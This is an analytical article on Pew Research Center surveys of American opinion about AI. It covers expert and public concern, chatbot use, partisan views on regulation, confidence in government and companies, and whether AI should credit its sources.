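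Among the experts, 15% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51% of the public. The experts were also less worried about job loss, with 25% extremely or very concerned, compared with 56% of the public. But the two groups were similarly worried about people getting inaccurate information from AI, which highly concerned about two-thirds of the public and 70% of the experts, and about biased decisions, which highly concerned 55% of each group.

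Experts may worry less because they know more about what AI systems can do, and their concern about bias and inaccuracy suggests that they don't simply dismiss problems. But bias and inaccuracy are faults in the technology, which AI researchers study. A computer scientist has no special insight into employment, because it depends on what companies do with the technology.

The other reading is that experts are calmer about automation because they are among those building it and have more to gain. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. But if self-interest explained everything, the experts should also have played down bias and false information, which damage AI's reputation, and they did not. A simpler possibility is that people who already like AI are more likely to make a career of it.

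The survey shows where the two groups disagree, but not why. Nearly everyone in the expert sample both knows a lot about AI and has a stake in its success, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. A better test would compare specialists with equal knowledge but different stakes in AI's success, or track students' views from before they enter the field.

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 33% of Americans with a postgraduate degree rated AI's benefits for society as high, compared with 20% of those with no more than a high school diploma. The postgraduates were also more likely to rate the risks as high (61% to 51%). If education is any guide to knowledge of AI, people who know more about it tend to see greater benefits and greater risks.

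### More people use chatbots, but opinion has not warmed

If unfamiliarity were the main cause of concern about AI, the spread of chatbots should have reduced it. Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, and that 24% now used them every day. Pew reworded the question between the two surveys, but the growth is probably real, because the old version asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot and should have counted even those who tried one once and gave up.

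About six in ten chatbot users, or 30% of all adults, thought that chatbots made them more productive, while only 5% of adults thought the opposite. But 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. National concern about AI was about the same in June 2026 as in August 2024. People can save time with a chatbot and still think that its widespread use will leave the country worse off.

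People who use AI more tend to be less worried about it. In June 2025, 42% of those who interacted with AI most often were more concerned than excited, compared with 62% of those who interacted with it least. But people who already like AI probably use it more, so the difference does not show that using AI reduces worry. Young adults are a strong reason to doubt that it does. They use chatbots more than older adults do, yet 48% of young adults expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

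## Regulation of AI and trust in government and companies

People can worry about AI without wanting the government to do anything about it, so Pew has asked about regulation separately. In the November 2021 survey, Rainie and colleagues described several technologies and asked which worried people more as each became widespread: that the government would go too far in regulating its use, or that it would not go far enough. These are the percentages who chose "not far enough":

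| Technology | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police use of facial recognition | 51 | 40 | 62 |
| Social media algorithms that look for false information | 53 | 42 | 63 |
| Driverless cars | 55 | 39 | 69 |

Nearly everyone else chose "too far", because Pew did not offer "not sure" and few people skipped the question. Only half of the sample answered these questions, and the 51% to 47% split on facial recognition was too close to show which side was larger.

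The parties differed much more clearly, with most Republicans fearing too much regulation of each technology and most Democrats fearing too little. The other half of the sample answered the same question about brain implants, gene editing of babies and robotic exoskeletons for manual labour. Across all six technologies, an average of 61% of Republicans feared that the government would go too far and 64% of Democrats feared that it would not go far enough, according to NHPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022).

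### People who fear regulation can still want strict rules

In the same survey, 87% of adults thought driverless cars should face a higher standard in safety tests than ordinary cars, yet 43% worried more about too much regulation of driverless cars than too little. These figures add up to 130%, so at least 30% of adults must have held both views.

Large majorities also wanted higher standards than existing ones for brain implants (83%), gene editing (80%) and exoskeletons (72%). Pew's question about standards did not mention the government, which may be why so many more people agreed.

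Republicans and Democrats disagreed partly about who should make the rules. For driverless cars, 66% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans wanted federal agencies to play a major role in setting standards. For facial recognition, 56% of Republicans wanted a major role for the police departments that use it, and 35% wanted one for federal agencies. A Republican who feared government overreach in 2021 may therefore have opposed federal rules but wanted careful testing and local rules.

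### By 2024, both parties feared too little regulation

In August 2024 Pew asked about AI as a whole, and this time it offered "not sure" as an answer. It put the same question to the AI experts, whom it had found through conference programmes. The topline from Pew Research Center (2025) gives these percentages:

| Greater concern about the US government | Public | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
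| It will not go far enough | 58 | 56 |
| It will go too far | 21 | 28 |
| Not sure | 21 | 16 |

Twice as many of the experts feared too little regulation as feared too much, even though people who work on AI have an obvious reason to resist regulation.

A person who chooses one answer may still worry about the other danger. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) quotes an expert at a nonprofit organisation who worried that "if we regulate too much, we're going to be left behind" but thought it "wild" to have no guardrails at all. In the survey, this expert would have had to say which worry was greater.

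Among the public, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans feared too little regulation. The Democratic figure is similar to the 2021 figures, but the Republican figure is at least 13 points higher than it was for any of the three AI technologies in that year's survey. The new "not sure" option can't explain the increase, since it should have drawn people away from both other answers. A change of president can't explain it either, because Joe Biden was in office during both surveys.

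The change of subject between the two surveys might explain the shift in Republicans' answers. Someone who wants police to be free to use facial recognition can still want limits on AI in general. ChatGPT also appeared between the two surveys, so the term "AI" probably brought different products to mind in 2024. Pew would have had to ask about driverless cars or facial recognition again to show how far Republicans had really changed their minds.

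### Should AI credit its sources?

Tyson and Kennedy (2024) reported a finding that comes closer to a specific rule in *Many Americans think generative AI programs should credit the sources they rely on*. In a February 2024 survey of 10,133 adults, 54% thought that generative AI programs, which produce text or images after training on large amounts of existing work, needed to credit the sources behind their responses. Another 14% thought they did not, and about a third were unsure. Tyson discussed the finding in April on a podcast, SHIFT's *People Think AI Should Credit its Sources* (2024).

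Pew also described seven kinds of output, and more people wanted credit in every one of them than in answer to the general question:

- 75% wanted it when a program matches a journalist's text nearly word for word.
- 67% wanted it for images in the style of a current artist, and 67% for text in the style of a current author.
- 65% wanted it for text in the style of a famous author who died many years ago.
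- 61% wanted it for information that many news organisations had reported.
- 60% wanted it for a summary of facts about the US population.

About six in ten also wanted credit for a film script in the style of a popular movie. The examples probably helped people with no opinion on the general question to form one. Only 19% were unsure about the journalist's text.

The answers have limited bearing on the lawsuits that authors, artists and news organisations have brought against AI companies. Those cases concern the use of copyrighted work without permission, and a company could name every source and still have no permission to use it. The public also asks for more than copyright law requires, since the law does not protect plain facts about the population. Pew didn't tell respondents that a program imitating a style may draw on thousands of works at once and often can't identify which ones.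 People might have answered differently if they had known this.

### Little confidence in government or companies

In 2024, 62% of Americans had "not too much" confidence or none in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and only 7% had a great deal or quite a bit. Confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly was similarly low, with 59% having little or none and 8% having a great deal or quite a bit.

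Most of the experts also lacked confidence in the government (53%) and in companies (55%). Pew Research Center found that 60% of experts at colleges and universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private businesses, but the two groups had similar views of the government. One university expert who had watched congressional hearings on AI said the lawmakers "don't understand it at all".

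At least 20% of adults must have both feared too little regulation and lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI, since the two shares, 58% and 62%, add up to 120%. The views are compatible because a person who expects the government to fall short has, by definition, little confidence in it. This makes the 58% harder to interpret, since some of these people wanted more rules, while others may mainly have been predicting that the government would fall short.

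### Do people judge AI policy by who is president?

By February 2026, the share of adults who lacked confidence in the government had risen to 67%, while the figure for companies was still 59%. The national figures hide large movements within the parties. Pew Research Center gives the percentages with little or no confidence:

| Group | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 |
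| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | 70 | 61 | 60 | 53 |
| Democrats | 54 | 74 | 59 | 65 |

Even the smallest of these changes, the 6-point rise in Democrats' distrust of companies, is more than sampling error would readily explain.

The changes may reflect people's views of the administration in office. Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second, and each time the president's party had more confidence in the government. But the changes differed in size, with distrust rising by 20 points among Democrats and falling by only 9 among Republicans.

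Suppose that the change of president moved the parties by equal amounts in opposite directions, and that something else moved both in the same direction. The partisan effect would then be 14.5 points and the shared loss of confidence 5.5 points:

- Republicans: −14.5 + 5.5 = −9
- Democrats: +14.5 + 5.5 = +20

The assumption of equal effects may be wrong, since Democrats may have reacted more strongly to Trump than Republicans had to Biden. Either way, party loyalty can't explain the general level of distrust, because 54% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI even when a president from their own party was in office.

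Confidence in companies moved in the same partisan directions as confidence in the government, though less far. Republicans went from being 1 point more distrustful of companies than Democrats to being 12 points less distrustful, a swing of 13 points, compared with 29 points for the government. This suggests that people were not judging only the administration, because then their confidence in companies should have stayed the same.

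The change of president probably explains much of the reversal, but AI also seems to have become more partisan. That would fit the answers to the concern question, on which Democrats have become more worried than Republicans. Some Democrats may also see the AI companies as allies of the administration, in which case distrust of one would spread to the other. These explanations are hard to separate with only two surveys. A third survey, taken after the presidency next changes parties, could show whether confidence reverses again.

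### The pace of AI and personal control

In the February 2026 survey, 63% of adults thought that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, and 2% thought it was too slow. The other 16% were unsure. A smaller share, 52%, were more concerned than excited about AI that June, so some people with mixed or even positive feelings about it probably also think it is moving too fast. Pew did not define "advancing", so some respondents may have been thinking of more powerful models and others of the spread of chatbots through schools and offices.

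The share of Americans who want more control over AI in their own lives rose from 55% in August 2024 to 61% in June 2025, according to the topline from Pew Research Center (2025). But the share who felt they had little or no control over whether AI was part of their lives barely changed, from 59% to 57%. The share who were unsure whether they wanted more control fell from 26% to 21%, which suggests that demand for control grew mainly because undecided people formed an opinion.

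In 2024, 57% of the AI experts wanted more control, about the same as the public. But 38% of the experts were comfortable with the control they had, twice the public's 19%. Few experts were unsure, compared with a quarter of the public.

It is hard for people to control AI if they can't tell when they are dealing with it. In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that 76% of adults thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether people or AI had made a picture, video or text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. Mandatory labels would address this problem directly, though people who want to know the difference may not want a law requiring labels.

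### How far the answers can guide lawmakers

A lawmaker who wants to regulate AI could cite the 58% who fear too little regulation or the 63% who think AI is advancing too quickly, but neither figure measures support for a particular bill. Pew asked about regulation and pace without mentioning any law or possible drawbacks, such as slower medical research or losing ground to China. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast might want stricter safety tests, a pause in development, or just a slower rollout at work.

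The regulation question also does not specify what the rules should prevent. In the same 2024 survey, 78% of adults were extremely or very concerned about people using AI to impersonate others, and 70% about the misuse of personal information. 35% thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans over the next 20 years, compared with 20% of the experts. A law against impersonation would do little to protect privacy, and neither that law nor a privacy law would do much about a dangerous AI system.

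In 2021, Pew asked about particular rules and found that their popularity varied. 71% of adults said they would find driverless cars more acceptable if there were regular reports on accidents, and 57% said the same about having a licensed driver in the vehicle. For police facial recognition, 64% would have found it more acceptable if officers were trained in the errors such systems make. Only 45% said the same about letting people without criminal records opt out of the databases, and 26% said that rule would make the technology less acceptable. General support for regulation is therefore a poor guide to how people will react to a specific requirement.

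These questions also don't measure how much the issue matters to voters. Someone can choose "not go far enough" and still never think about AI policy when voting. An opponent of regulation who cares deeply about the issue may influence a politician more than several mild supporters.

The best reply to these doubts is that several surveys found similar results, which a fluke of wording in one survey could hardly produce. More people feared too little regulation than too much for driverless cars and social media algorithms in 2021, and for AI in general in 2024. By 2024 this was true of both parties and of the experts. All five pollsters whom Roser compared in 2026 also found more Americans negative about AI than positive.

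But Republicans and Democrats agree only in the 2024 results, which predate Trump's return to office. Since then the parties have swapped places on confidence in the government and moved apart on confidence in companies, so they may no longer agree about regulation either. In 2024 only 21% of Americans were more worried about too much regulation of AI than too little, which is strong evidence that most did not fear heavy regulation. To find out whether voters would support a particular bill today, a pollster would have to describe what it requires, what it might cost and who would enforce it.
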